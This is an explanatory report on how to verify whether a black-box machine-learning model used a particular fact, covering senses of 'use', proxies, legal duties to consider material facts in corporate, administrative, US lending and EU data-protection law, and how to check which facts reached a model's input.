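# Verifying what information a black-box machine-learning model used

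## What it means for a model to use a fact, and why this is hard to see

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) notes that companies and public bodies use or are considering such models for decisions about credit, hiring, child welfare, tax audits, pre-trial detention and sentencing. Some of these models return a score, while others, the language models behind chatbots, return text.

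People who rely on a model, or whom it scores, often need to know whether a particular fact entered its analysis. A loan applicant wants to know whether the letter she sent made any difference. A court may have to determine whether an agency considered a material fact, which is one so important that a proper decision of that kind has to consider it. A doctor may worry that a diagnosis rests on the patient's race and not on the scan. In each case the model is a black box, meaning its user can see the output but not how the model got there from the input, because that process is secret, too complex, or both. Finding out what information the model used therefore takes other evidence, and anyone collecting it first has to settle what "used" means, because the word covers at least five different claims.

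### How a model learns

A lender might have records of 100,000 past loans. Each record holds some inputs (income, debts, years in the same job) and an outcome, repaid or not. A developer chooses a model, which is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and sets the parameters to more or less arbitrary starting values. A training algorithm then runs the model on the past loans, measures how far its predictions are from the actual outcomes, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the errors stop shrinking. The developer then stops adjusting the parameters, and the lender runs the model on new applicants.

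Most of the best-known systems today are neural networks, whose parameters are mainly "weights", the strengths of connections between simple processing units in successive layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how each layer turns the data into something more abstract. In an image model, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces or objects. These patterns emerge as training adjusts the weights, without any programmer specifying them. Language models are trained in the same way, first on very large amounts of text and then in further rounds. Many of them write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same weights produce both this passage and the answer, so the passage cannot simply be taken as a record of how the model reached the answer.

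A model's parameters can't be read as reasons because training never required them to be readable that way. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) point out in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that standard methods search for correlations that predict well, with no concern for explanation beyond the statistical sense. A trained network has weights, each an unlabelled number whose effect depends on many others, rather than sentences like "a recent default counts against the applicant", which a bank's lending manual might contain.

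Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, studied a network that reduces each X-ray to 1,024 numbers, from which a final layer calculates the probability of various diseases. None of these numbers has a labelled meaning, so even someone who knows that a scan carries information about the patient's race cannot easily check whether the final layer uses it. The difficulty is greater for large language models. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic writes in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers do have partial methods for looking inside models.

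### Where the opacity comes from

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three obstacles that people tend to lump together as "opacity": deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and complexity that remains after full disclosure. Selbst and Barocas adopted and extended her scheme in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018).

Many people don't know that certain consumer scores exist, often because the firms that calculate them sell to other businesses. More commonly, people know about a score but cannot find out how it works. Firms' main reasons for withholding the details are that the method is a trade secret and that applicants who knew it would game it. These are sometimes good reasons, but an order to disclose removes the obstacle of secrecy either way, at least for whoever receives the documents.

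Disclosure helps only readers who can understand what is disclosed. Most loan applicants would understand little of a model's source code, and even some training in programming may not be enough. People have long needed experts to read the records of a pension fund or an engineering firm, and an expert can help here too.

Complexity is different because it is an obstacle even for experts. Police in Durham, England, adopted a model called HART to forecast reoffending. It combines the results of many hundreds of decision trees, which are flow charts of questions. According to *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018), the trees contain nearly 4.5 million decision points, each depending on others. Anyone with the file could follow a single path through a single tree, but nobody could work out the reason for a forecast by reading the whole model.

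Selbst and Barocas call this condition inscrutability. They borrow a practical test for it from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which is whether a person can run the model in their head. This is easier when the model has few inputs, each input pushes the result in only one direction, equal steps in an input produce equal steps in the output, and small changes never cause sudden jumps. Learned models often have none of these properties.

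They add a further property, nonintuitiveness. A model may be readable and still rely on a relationship that makes no sense to anyone, such as a link between the fruit people eat at breakfast and the shoes they will buy. This matters a great deal for judging whether a decision was justified, but less for verifying what the model used, because a reader can see that a rule is there even if it makes no sense. Inscrutability is harder for verification, because even someone with a court order or a hired expert cannot establish what an inscrutable model used by reading it alone.

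### Five senses of "used"

Opacity is only half of the trouble, though. The other half shows up in a formula that anybody can read. Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

score = 70 − 30 × (default at the credit bureau OR default in the bank's own file) + 5 × (hardship letter on file)

Each item in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and "OR" means that the deduction is the same whether one record or both show a default. Approval needs 50 points. An applicant has a default in both records and has sent a letter explaining her hardship. Her score is 70 − 30 + 5 = 45, so the lender refuses the loan. Which facts did the formula use?

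In the weakest sense, the model used all three facts. A fact is *supplied* if it was in the input the model received when it produced the output, and both default records and the letter were there. This is worth checking because facts sometimes don't reach the model. If a clerk had left the letter in a tray, the score would have been 40, and studying the formula would not have revealed why. But supplying a fact doesn't guarantee that the model does anything with it.

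A fact is *encoded* if someone could recover it from the model's internal state, whether or not it affects the output. The formula has a very small internal state. Its first step merges the two default records into a single yes or no. After that step, someone could recover from a "yes" that the applicant has a default somewhere, but not whether the bank's own file shows one, even though the lender supplied that information.

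Large networks, by contrast, tend to encode much more than their task needs. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that sorts coloured shapes by colour. The model may combine two measurements to identify colour, and a different combination of them would perfectly separate circles from crosses. Shape is then fully encoded but does not affect the answer. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) found a similar gap in real models trained on recordings of brain activity. It tested 63 features of the signal in 15 settings each, for a total of 945 cases. The models encoded the feature and relied on it in 68.6% of cases. In 21.1%, they encoded it but the test found no reliance on it, and in the remaining 10.4% they did not encode it. Encoding was therefore a decent indicator of use in that study, but it was wrong too often to be relied on in a dispute.

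A fact is *influential* if changing it, with the rest held as stated, would change the model's output. The letter is influential: without it the score drops from 45 to 40. The bureau's default record is not. Take it away and the bank's record still triggers the deduction, so the score stays at 45. The same goes for the bank's record if the bureau's stays in place. Take both away and the score is 75. The lender could say quite truthfully that the bureau record made no difference to this applicant, and a critic could say just as truthfully that her defaults cost her 30 points. They disagree only about what to hold fixed, which is why the definition has to mention it. (How to run such tests on a model that nobody can read comes later.)

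A fact is *decisive* if changing it would change the decision and not only the score. The two defaults together are decisive, because without them the score would be 75, above the cutoff of 50. The letter is not decisive, because the score is below the cutoff with it (45) or without it (40). The letter could not be decisive for any applicant, because the formula gives only 70 or 75 to applicants with no default and 40 or 45 to those with one or two, and the letter's five points never move a score across the cutoff.

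The lender can show that the applicant's hardship letter was on file, that the formula took it as an input, and that it raised her score. She can show that nothing she might have written would have got her the loan. Both are right, and running the formula again will not settle whether the lender considered her hardship, because they still disagree about whether it received its *proper weight*. That depends on a standard from outside the model, such as a statute, a contract, or the lender's published policy. In some settings, the standard may allow a small effect that never changes a decision. In others, such an effect would look like a pretence of considering the fact. Giving a fact decisive weight can also violate the standard, if the fact should have counted for less or not at all.

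### Facts that act without being supplied

A fact can't be ruled out just because it is missing from the input, since another input may be a *proxy* for it, meaning that it carries information about the fact and can stand in for it. The loan formula has no field for illness, but suppose that most of the people who send hardship letters have recently fallen ill. People who have recently fallen ill then tend to get five extra points, although the lender never recorded anyone's health. Nobody can test this by changing the "illness" input, because there isn't one.

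*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a definition with two conditions. The program must contain a calculation whose result is strongly associated with the protected fact, and that result must causally influence the output. The paper measures association and influence on scales from 0 to 1, so somebody has to choose how much of each is too much. The calculation can be a single input or a combination of several that reveal little separately.

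Datta and colleagues start their examples from the American retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for predicting from shopping histories which customers were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. A shop might take pregnancy status directly from its pharmacy's prescription data. It might never hold that information, and instead send the adverts to anyone whose recent purchases suggest pregnancy. Or it might choose its adverts based on purchases unrelated to pregnancy, even though it could have inferred who was pregnant. Datta and colleagues sensibly don't count this last case as use, because almost any data correlates with something sensitive, and if every correlation counted, nearly every model would be at fault.

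Datta and colleagues call the awkward case masked. The shop picks out pregnant customers from their purchases as before, but also sends baby adverts to people who are not pregnant and who shop there so rarely that they will never see them. An auditor who compares the recipients with everyone else now finds no link with pregnancy, even though the shop still uses a prediction of pregnancy to select customers. It is difficult to tell this apart from the innocent case by measuring associations from outside, so Datta and colleagues look at the program's code. Their software finds the proxy, and a human judge decides whether its use is acceptable. A lender's use of income, for instance, might be acceptable even where income reveals something about health, because income bears directly on whether the applicant can repay.

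A model can get information about a patient's race from medical images even when race is not a separate input. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) found that models could detect race from chest X-rays, which expert radiologists are not known to be able to do. Obvious explanations such as body-mass index and breast density did not account for this. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a model given only body-mass index scored 0.55, while the image models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of similar body-mass index. For mammograms, breast density and age together gave a score of 0.61, while the images gave 0.81. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that even models trained only to detect disease held significant information about age, race and sex. This was true for eye and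 skin images as well as X-rays.

A patient's race can be recoverable even when the diagnosis does not depend on it. Glocker and colleagues studied a disease model whose false-positive rate for the label "no finding" (the share of sick patients it labelled healthy) was 23% for Black patients, against a target of 20%. When they rebuilt the test set so that racial groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease, the rate fell to 20%, which suggests that the gap came mostly from the makeup of the original test set. For another label, fluid around the lungs, differences remained after the same correction. Race was recoverable in both cases, so recoverability alone could not distinguish them.

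### People are opaque too

An obvious reply is that human decision-makers are black boxes too, and there is good evidence for this. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people failed to report what had affected them. In one, participants who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound was fake, and it stayed steady during the snake pictures. Afterwards, these participants went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sound without believing it was their heartbeat, yet they described themselves as no less frightened. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their judgements by offering a plausible theory of what would cause them. The theory is sometimes correct, particularly when the real influence was both noticeable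 and plausible. Other psychologists have defended verbal reports as evidence, but few would treat a stated reason as a full record of how a judgement was made.

Some philosophers suspect a double standard in demanding more explanation from machines than from people. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) illustrates this objection with a hiring committee, which can explain its decision by saying that a candidate's references were unconvincing, without anyone asking about the state of its members' neurons. In *What does it mean to ask for an "explainable" algorithm?*, Ed Felten (2017) suggests that explainability may be a set of common-sense principles that any system should meet, rather than a problem specific to algorithms.

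The objection is strong against a demand to understand every step inside a model. It is much weaker against the narrower demand to know whether a particular fact counted, which people routinely make of committees. Institutions have had a long time to develop ways of making human decisions answerable on that point. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists several, including written criteria, training about unconscious bias, and panels in place of single deciders. These work without revealing a decider's thoughts, by limiting what the decider may rely on and giving others a chance to notice errors. They also assume that the people involved can explain the criteria to one another. Strandburg argues that an inscrutable model interrupts those explanations between the people who set a system's goals, those who write its criteria and those who apply them. As a result, she argues, it becomes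 harder to judge whether the criteria will work in an unusual case. A person who complains that the system ignored an important fact is quite likely to be an unusual case.

In one respect, a model is easier to test than a loan officer, because anyone with access to it can run it again on an altered file as often as they like. A loan officer asked to decide the same application with and without the letter cannot forget the first decision before making the second.

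## Deciding what has to be shown: legal duties to consider material facts

Rerunning a model is of little use until the investigator knows what the result has to prove. A test showing that a hardship letter added five points to an applicant's score might satisfy a rule that the lender must take the letter into account, but it would not help a lender that must name the main reason for a refusal. The legal duty also determines who has to produce the evidence and how closely a court will examine it.

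Company directors, public officials, American lenders and European scoring firms all have legal duties to consider material facts. Courts judge directors and officials mainly on what they found out and considered before deciding, whereas lenders and scoring firms must account for what the scoring system itself did. A test of the model can therefore be central evidence against a lender but may only be background in a case against a director.

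### Company directors

The Delaware Supreme Court set out the leading American version of the directors' duty in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000). Disney had hired Michael Ovitz as its president and let him go after little more than a year, with a payoff that shareholders valued at over $140 million. They complained that nobody on the board had calculated the cost of an early exit before approving his contract. The court held that directors must consider the material facts reasonably available to them, but not every fact, and that a claimant must show gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. Disney's board had relied on a pay consultant, and relying on an expert normally protects a board from liability. A board can lose that protection if it failed to consider a fact so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. The court found the complaint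 inadequate but let the shareholders amend it, and the directors eventually won.

Suppose a board is deciding whether to buy a rival whose pension fund has a large deficit, and a model values the rival at $2 billion. If the deficit was in the board papers and the directors discussed it, they considered it, even if nobody gave the model the deficit figure. If only the model received the figure, the directors would have to argue that they considered the deficit by relying on a valuation that reflected it. They would want evidence that the model received the figure and that it affected the valuation, and they would also have to defend their reliance on the model. If neither the directors nor the model had the figure, the question is whether it was reasonably available, which testing the model cannot answer. Nobody has to show that the deficit was decisive, because the directors must consider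 it but can largely decide how much weight to give it.

Whether a board may rely on a model it cannot interpret is less settled. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, imagines a board that asks an AI system to predict what the market would pay for the company's shares if it went public. The prediction may depend on the company's credit rating, but also on the chief executive's looks or the hours of sunshine, and with a black box the board will not know which. She doesn't treat this as reason enough to reject the model, because it may predict far better than older methods, and a board that ignored it would also be taking a risk.

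Langenbucher considers two ways of fitting such a model into existing law. One treats it as a technical tool, like a pocket calculator or a spreadsheet. The board must ensure that the tool meets market standards and that staff use it properly, but the decision remains the board's own, arguably even if it follows the output more or less blindly. The other treats the model like a human expert. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and carefully chosen outside experts, all of whom a director can question. German courts expect more. In one case, directors had relied on a law firm's advice about a capital increase that turned out to be unlawful, and the court held that they should have checked for themselves whether the advice was plausible. A director can do that by asking the lawyer to explain. The board cannot question a black-box model in this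 way and does not learn which variables mattered or how much, so Langenbucher thinks that neither comparison quite works.

Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, addressed the same problem in a May 2026 lecture, *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*. Australia's statutory business judgment rule gives a defence to directors who decide in good faith, have no material personal interest in the matter, inform themselves as far as they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. Bell (2026) finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could use this defence. One reason is that the belief must be the director's own and rest on some arguable line of reasoning, which an unexplained output may not supply. He adds that the rule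 protects only conscious judgments, and a director who adopts a recommendation blindly has probably not made one.

The reasoning doesn't have to be good. An Australian judge held in 2018 that a belief can be rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing, and under the statute a belief counts as rational unless no reasonable person in the director's position would hold it. But on the current authorities the directors have to prove that they meet the conditions, as they do in Germany. In Delaware the claimant has to overcome a presumption in the board's favour. The same thin set of board minutes could therefore be good enough in Delaware and fatal to the defence in Sydney. (An Australian director who loses the defence is not automatically liable, since a court would still have to find a lack of reasonable care.)

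Another Australian provision favours directors more on this point, because it presumes that their reliance on advice was reasonable and so puts the burden of proof back on the challenger. But it applies only if an employee, professional adviser, fellow director or board committee gave or prepared the advice, and only if the director assessed it independently. Bell asks how anyone could do that when neither the data behind the advice nor the reasoning is knowable. He also notes that directors can delegate their powers only to persons, and AI systems are not persons under Australian company law.

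Bell and Langenbucher would both allow black-box models in the boardroom. Bell discusses other scholars' suggestion that directors may come to need AI to be properly informed, though he thinks it may be too much to expect a board to consult everything on the internet. He all but rules out, however, adopting a model's output without adding anything. A director's best evidence is therefore a record of the board's own thinking, including which facts it had, what it asked the model and why it agreed with the answer. Bell suggests that boards require managers to disclose whether they used AI in preparing a report, how they obtained the information and what they did to verify it. Such records can also be used against the people who keep them. In a recent Delaware case, a chief executive followed a strategy that ChatGPT had drawn up for him, and the other side used the chatbot's answers as evidence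 against him at trial.

### Public officials

British public authorities also have a duty to gather information before they decide. The duty is named after *Tameside*, a 1970s case about schools that *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies to AI. A newly elected council in Tameside dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. That left little time to select pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education decided the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the plan it had dropped.

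The minister lost in court. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

Courts enforce the duty leniently. The authority decides what to look into and how far to go, and a challenger cannot succeed merely by showing that further inquiries would have been sensible. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational, and the challenger normally has to prove this. However, the Court of Appeal added in 2019 that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority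 has the relevant information.

Huq argues that when an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, the official has to make reasonable inquiries about the system as well as about the person. The official should find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is, and should inquire further the more the decision relies on it. This duty would matter most for decisions that a human signs. Since February 2026, UK data protection law has provided specific safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, including rights to information and to contest the decision. Those safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, however much the AI influenced the outcome.

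Suppose a housing officer uses a system that ranks applicants by need, and one applicant has sent in a medical report. An officer who reads the report has considered it, whatever the system did, but one who relies on the ranking and assumes the system took the report into account may be wrong. If the system cannot open attachments, one question to the supplier would have revealed this, and the failure to ask looks much like the minister's failure in *Tameside*. The claim to prove here is that the report never reached the model, which is usually much easier to establish than how the model weighed it.

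Paul Craig, whose *Administrative Law* Huq cites, doubts that the usual standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the usual standard is adequate, because what an authority needs to know to decide rationally depends on what it is relying on. A court could adopt Huq's view without inventing a new test. But the existing test is lenient, so an authority that had read the supplier's accuracy report and asked a few questions would probably satisfy it, even if the report did not cover the kind of case in hand.

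Huq's argument comes from a December 2026 blog post, not a ruling. Others have had similar ideas. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, lectured on where judicial review is suited to scrutinising AI and where it is not yet. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns local authorities in *AI in local decision making* that they may struggle to defend a decision under *Tameside* if they can't explain the origin, relevance or quality of key inputs.

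### Lenders in the United States

Under Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on the rule. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure, as with the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can just give "length of residence" as a reason.

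The regulation, as quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on a bankers' forum, doesn't allow a lender to simply answer that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, or to tick whichever reason on a standard form comes closest. Under the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender that looks only at references from banks and similar institutions should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would point the applicant to something the lender never considered.

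To meet this duty, a lender needs evidence of which factors were influential and a way to rank them. It can easily miss an influential factor. With the earlier loan formula, a lender that removed one input at a time would find that only the hardship letter changed the applicant's score, and that the letter raised it. The lender would have no reason to give for a refusal that her defaults plainly caused, unless it also removed the two default records together. The commentary accepts more than one method of choosing the reasons, but they must be the real reasons for the refusal.

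When a lender combines a score with an officer's judgement, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring and an officer then refuses her, the notice must give factors that the officer reviewed, even if the model had scored the same factors. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses her after a further look, the reasons must come from both stages. Anyone who wants to challenge a notice should therefore first find out whether the model or the officer turned the applicant down, because testing the model would be wasted effort if she passed it.

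In a lawsuit, the applicant would ordinarily have to prove that the stated reasons were not the real ones, which is hard to do from outside the bank. The commentary helps her because it requires the stated reasons to be accurate. Directors and officials can be wrong and still be protected, but a lender that names the wrong factor has given an inaccurate notice, even if it had sensible grounds for choosing that factor.

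The rule is still in place, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance. A 2022 CFPB circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms confirmed that the notice duty still applied to lenders who used AI or machine learning, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. Another circular covered the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. NCLC (2025), an organisation of consumer lawyers, counted 67 documents withdrawn that day and explained how lawyers could still use them in litigation.

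Withdrawing a circular does not change the regulation it interprets. The CFPB has also rolled back fair-lending rules, as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* mentions, but in August 2026 the commentary on notices still contained the requirements described here. So a lender with an inscrutable model still has to find the principal reasons.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will also have to show customers all the data that the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and offer a way to correct mistakes. A full list of the data would show an applicant what the bank supplied to the model, which the federal notice does not, but it would not show which items affected the decision.

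### People scored in the European Union

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her insufficiently creditworthy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what the agency had to tell her.

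CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (2023), the Court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the business receiving the score draws strongly on it. This matters because the agency knows how it calculated the score, and the phone company may not.

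The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the score it had given CK. The agency objected that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused, saying that the agency had already met its obligations, although the agency had told her nothing more since the judgment.

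She went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list contained the following:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value (all ages from 30 to 39, for instance)

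So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores from the six months before and six months after hers, all calculated by the same rule.

The comparison scores would allow CK to verify an explanation. A single score cannot confirm a formula, because any number of formulas produce the same result. If a lender tells an applicant that she scored 45 because of a default and a letter (70 − 30 + 5), she can't rule out that it gives 45 to everybody in her postcode. If the lender can show that neighbours without a default scored 70 or 75, that possibility is ruled out. Each further case makes a false formula harder to maintain. However, the checker needs to see the other people's data as well as their scores, and those people have a right to privacy.

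The Vienna court had a particular reason to want a check, because it saw clear indications that what the agency had told CK was false. The information she received, including the score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but her actual profile had led to the conclusion that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. If that is right, the agency had explained a different assessment from the one that lost her the contract, and more detail about equal weighting would not have helped.

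The Court of Justice held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that she must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used in the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient on its own, because most people could not follow it. The complexity of the system does not excuse the agency from giving an explanation. The Court suggested that in a case like this it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation describes which data were influential or, if the result is the refusal itself, decisive.

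The Court left the Vienna court to establish the facts about the mismatch, but ruled that if the agency had never given CK the profile it prepared for the phone company, she is entitled to see it. If the result of that profile differed from the result she was given, the agency has to explain the difference.

The word "actually" in this ruling makes a plausible but false explanation a breach. CK does not have to prove anything about the model to get her explanation. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and an explanation simple enough for her to follow may give her no way to test it. If the agency told her that a different address would have changed the result, she would have to take its word for it.

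The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly remedies this. A firm that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A member state cannot fix the outcome in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian provision that as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge or regulator with the time and expertise could therefore check the explanation against the formula and the comparison scores, even if CK never saw them.

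Two newer EU laws add further rights. Article 86 of the AI Act covers significant adverse decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The person affected can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article can apply even where a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check the current consolidated text.

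When a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets the borrower ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review of the decision. The directive requires member states to apply their implementing laws from 20 November 2026. It also bans the use of health data, other specially protected categories of data and social network data in the assessment. A borrower who suspects a breach of that ban has to establish that the lender used a fact, possibly through a proxy, whereas the complaint in most of the disputes above is that somebody ignored one.

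### Whether validating the whole system is enough

A model's owner may offer to prove that the system works instead of accounting for the individual case. Validation means running a model on many cases with known outcomes and counting how often it is right. There is a reasonable argument for accepting this. Doctors trust a blood test because of its track record, without following the chemistry in each sample. An explanation can also be false, as CK's may have been, whereas an error rate comes from comparing predictions with actual outcomes.

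The argument has considerable force for directors and officials. A model's track record is among the best evidence of whether it was reasonable to rely on the model, and much of Huq's inquiry into a system's reliability would consist of examining that record. But Huq wants that inquiry in addition to the one about the individual's circumstances. Similarly, a board that knows its valuation model leaves out pensions still has to consider a pension deficit, even if the model is usually right.

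Lenders and scoring firms cannot use validation this way. Regulation B requires disclosure of the factors actually scored, and the ruling in CK's case requires an explanation of the principles actually applied to her data, but an accuracy figure provides neither. Regulation B already treats it as insufficient to tell a refused applicant that she missed the qualifying score, and she would learn even less from the model's error rate.

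Overall accuracy can also hide the failure that a complainant alleges. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 200 of them send a hardship letter, and the letter should change the decision in 100 of those 200 cases. A model that cannot read letters gets those 100 cases wrong. If it gets all the others right, it is 99% accurate even though it ignored every letter.

A more careful validation would report separately on the 200 cases, where the same model is right only half the time. Doing well on those cases would be decent evidence that a model generally responds to letters, and so some evidence that it responded to a particular one. It would still not show that the applicant's own letter ever reached the model.

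## Checking which facts reached the model

Finding out whether an applicant's letter reached the model requires comparing the lender's file with the input the model received. The two differ because software turns the file into numbers or text before the model runs, and a fact can drop out or change at any step.

### From the file to the input

The investigator starts with the source records as they stood on the day of the decision: the credit bureau's report, the bank's account history, the application form, letters and emails. The date matters because the bureau may have corrected a default since then, and a letter that arrived the next day could not have affected the decision.

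Software then extracts values from these records, for example by reading an income figure off a scanned payslip. It may fail on handwriting, a photograph or an unfamiliar file format. Coding then puts each value into the form the model expects. "Self-employed" might become category 3, and the input will be wrong if another version of the software uses 3 for "unemployed". A person filling in a questionnaire can also tick the wrong box. One prisoner alleged that such an error affected his score from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending.

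Many models cannot run with a gap in the input, so the software fills it. Suppose a lender's model uses monthly income, and the software replaces any missing income with the median for all applicants, $3,200. If an applicant's payslip does not scan properly, the model receives $3,200 as her income, and anyone who reads the input later will see a plausible figure that is not based on what she earns. Filling gaps with zero is ambiguous when zero is also a real answer. A zero for "hardship letter" could mean that she sent none, that nobody looked, or that the software failed to open it.

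Some facts are never entered into the model. A form may ask 60 questions when the model takes only 40 of the answers, because the developer found that the other 20 did not improve its predictions. An applicant who sees all her answers on the loan officer's screen may assume that the model received them all.

Software assembles a language model's input into one long text from the operator's standing instructions (which users often cannot see), the question, earlier messages and extracts from documents. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and accept only a limited number of them. Suppose the operator caps the input at 8,000 tokens and a loan file runs to 11,000. If the software keeps the first 8,000 and the hardship letter begins at token 9,500, the model gets none of the letter. Many current models accept far longer texts, but an operator may set a lower limit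 to save money.

Other systems keep the input short by searching the file first. A search program splits the documents into passages, ranks them by how well they match the question, and passes on only the best few. If the letter ranks sixth and the program passes on five passages, the letter was searched but not supplied. A list of the documents searched is therefore no substitute for the passages themselves. (Whether a language model used a passage that it did receive is a separate matter, and harder to establish.)

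An investigator who wants to rerun the decision also needs the model's version and settings. Language models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are, and a random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines which random numbers it produces.

Even with all of this, a rerun may not reproduce a language model's text. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that results vary with the low-level code, the number of requests processed together and the order of additions, and that a single changed token changes every later one. A different answer on a rerun is therefore weak evidence of a different input. A small scoring formula that works in whole numbers doesn't have this problem.

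### The unread letter

In the earlier loan example, the applicant's two default records and her hardship letter gave her a score of 45, against a cutoff of 50. Suppose her letter is on file as a scanned image. The lender's software cannot read scans, so it codes the letter as absent. The model receives "default, default, no letter" and returns 40 instead of 45.

Nothing is wrong with the model. An expert could correctly report that letters add five points and that the applicant got none of them because the input contained no letter. But any accurate account of how the model got from its input to 40 would leave out the fault, which happened before the model ran. The only way to find it is to compare the input values with the file, and the applicant can do this herself because she knows she sent a letter. This is a good reason to ask a lender for the values as well as the reasons, as the court's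 expert recommended in CK's case.

If the lender kept no record of the input, an investigator can still code the file by hand and rerun the model. Here the rerun gives 45, but the lender's records show a score of 40, so something went wrong between the file and the model. A matching score would be weaker evidence, because the score can be the same even when a fact is missing. For example, if the software had read the letter but failed to load the bureau's report, the bank's own record would still have triggered the deduction, and the original score would have been 45, the same as the rerun.

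The lender may say that the error was harmless because she would have missed the cutoff of 50 with either score. Under a rule that requires accurate reasons for a refusal, that is a fairly good answer, since her defaults were the real reason. The answer is weaker under a duty to consider the letter, unless an officer read the letter separately.

If the record shows that the input did not include the letter, the letter cannot have affected the score. Her hardship could still have affected it, but only through a proxy. For example, if the formula also counted recent falls in her bank balance, an illness that stopped her working could lower her score even if nobody entered the illness as an input. With a language model, a person's name can be a proxy, because the model may have learned about that person's well-publicised bankruptcy during training and may use it when the name appears in the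 input.

Finding a fact in the input is less conclusive than finding that it is missing, because a fact the model received may not have affected its output, as with the bureau's default record.

### What the log has to hold

A log that could settle a dispute of this kind would contain:

- the source records, with the date of each version
- the exact input after all extraction, coding, filling and cutting, which for a language model means the complete text, including the operator's instructions and any search results
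- a mark on each value showing whether software read it, a person typed it or the software filled a gap, along with any error messages
- the versions of the model and of the software that prepared the input
- the settings and the random seed
- the output, the cutoff, and what any human reviewer did with the result

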